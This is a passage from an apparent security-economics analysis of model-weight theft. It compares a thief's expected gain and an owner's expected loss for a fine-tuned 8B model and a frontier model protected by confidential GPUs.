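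- Stolen weights are worth to the thief what it would cost to build the model.

The thief's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the weights, minus the cost of the attack.

| | Fine-tuned 8B model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights to a thief | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected value of an attack at 50% success | $250,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of the attack | $250,000 | $250,000 |
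| Expected gain | $0 | About $499.75 million |
| Success rate below which the attack loses money | 50% | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |

This flawed protection is enough for the fine-tuned model. If the weights were in an ordinary file, the customer could copy them for almost nothing and gain nearly $500,000. The confidential GPU removes that profit, and any risk of a lawsuit turns the attack into a loss. For the frontier model, the same hardware barely reduces the thief's gain. To make that attack unprofitable, the protection would have to stop all but one attempt in 4,000 or raise the cost of an attempt to $500 million, which only RAND's strongest class of attacker could spend.

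The owner's expected losses support the same conclusion. If each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, and a loss costs the owner what the model cost to build, the expected yearly loss is $10,000 for the fine-tuned model and $20 million for the frontier model. A licence fee could easily cover $10,000. Few customers would pay an extra $20 million a year for each site, and that sum excludes any harm the stolen model might do to the public.

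The result for the small model depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If published attack tools such as DDRop's cut the cost of an attempt to $20,000, the thief's expected gain from the fine-tuned model would rise from zero to $230,000. Defeating masking on an ordinary GPU might already cost that little, because the thief needs no special hardware and can download the public base model.

Imitation also limits how much the owner of the small model should spend on protection. Suppose a competitor could train a surrogate worth 80% as much as the original for $50,000. The competitor would gain $350,000 without attacking any hardware, more than theft would bring even at $20,000 an attempt. The owner's next dollar would then be better spent on limiting bulk queries than on stronger hardware protection. This reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier model, because a state may want an exact copy for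 its capabilities, regardless of its market value.
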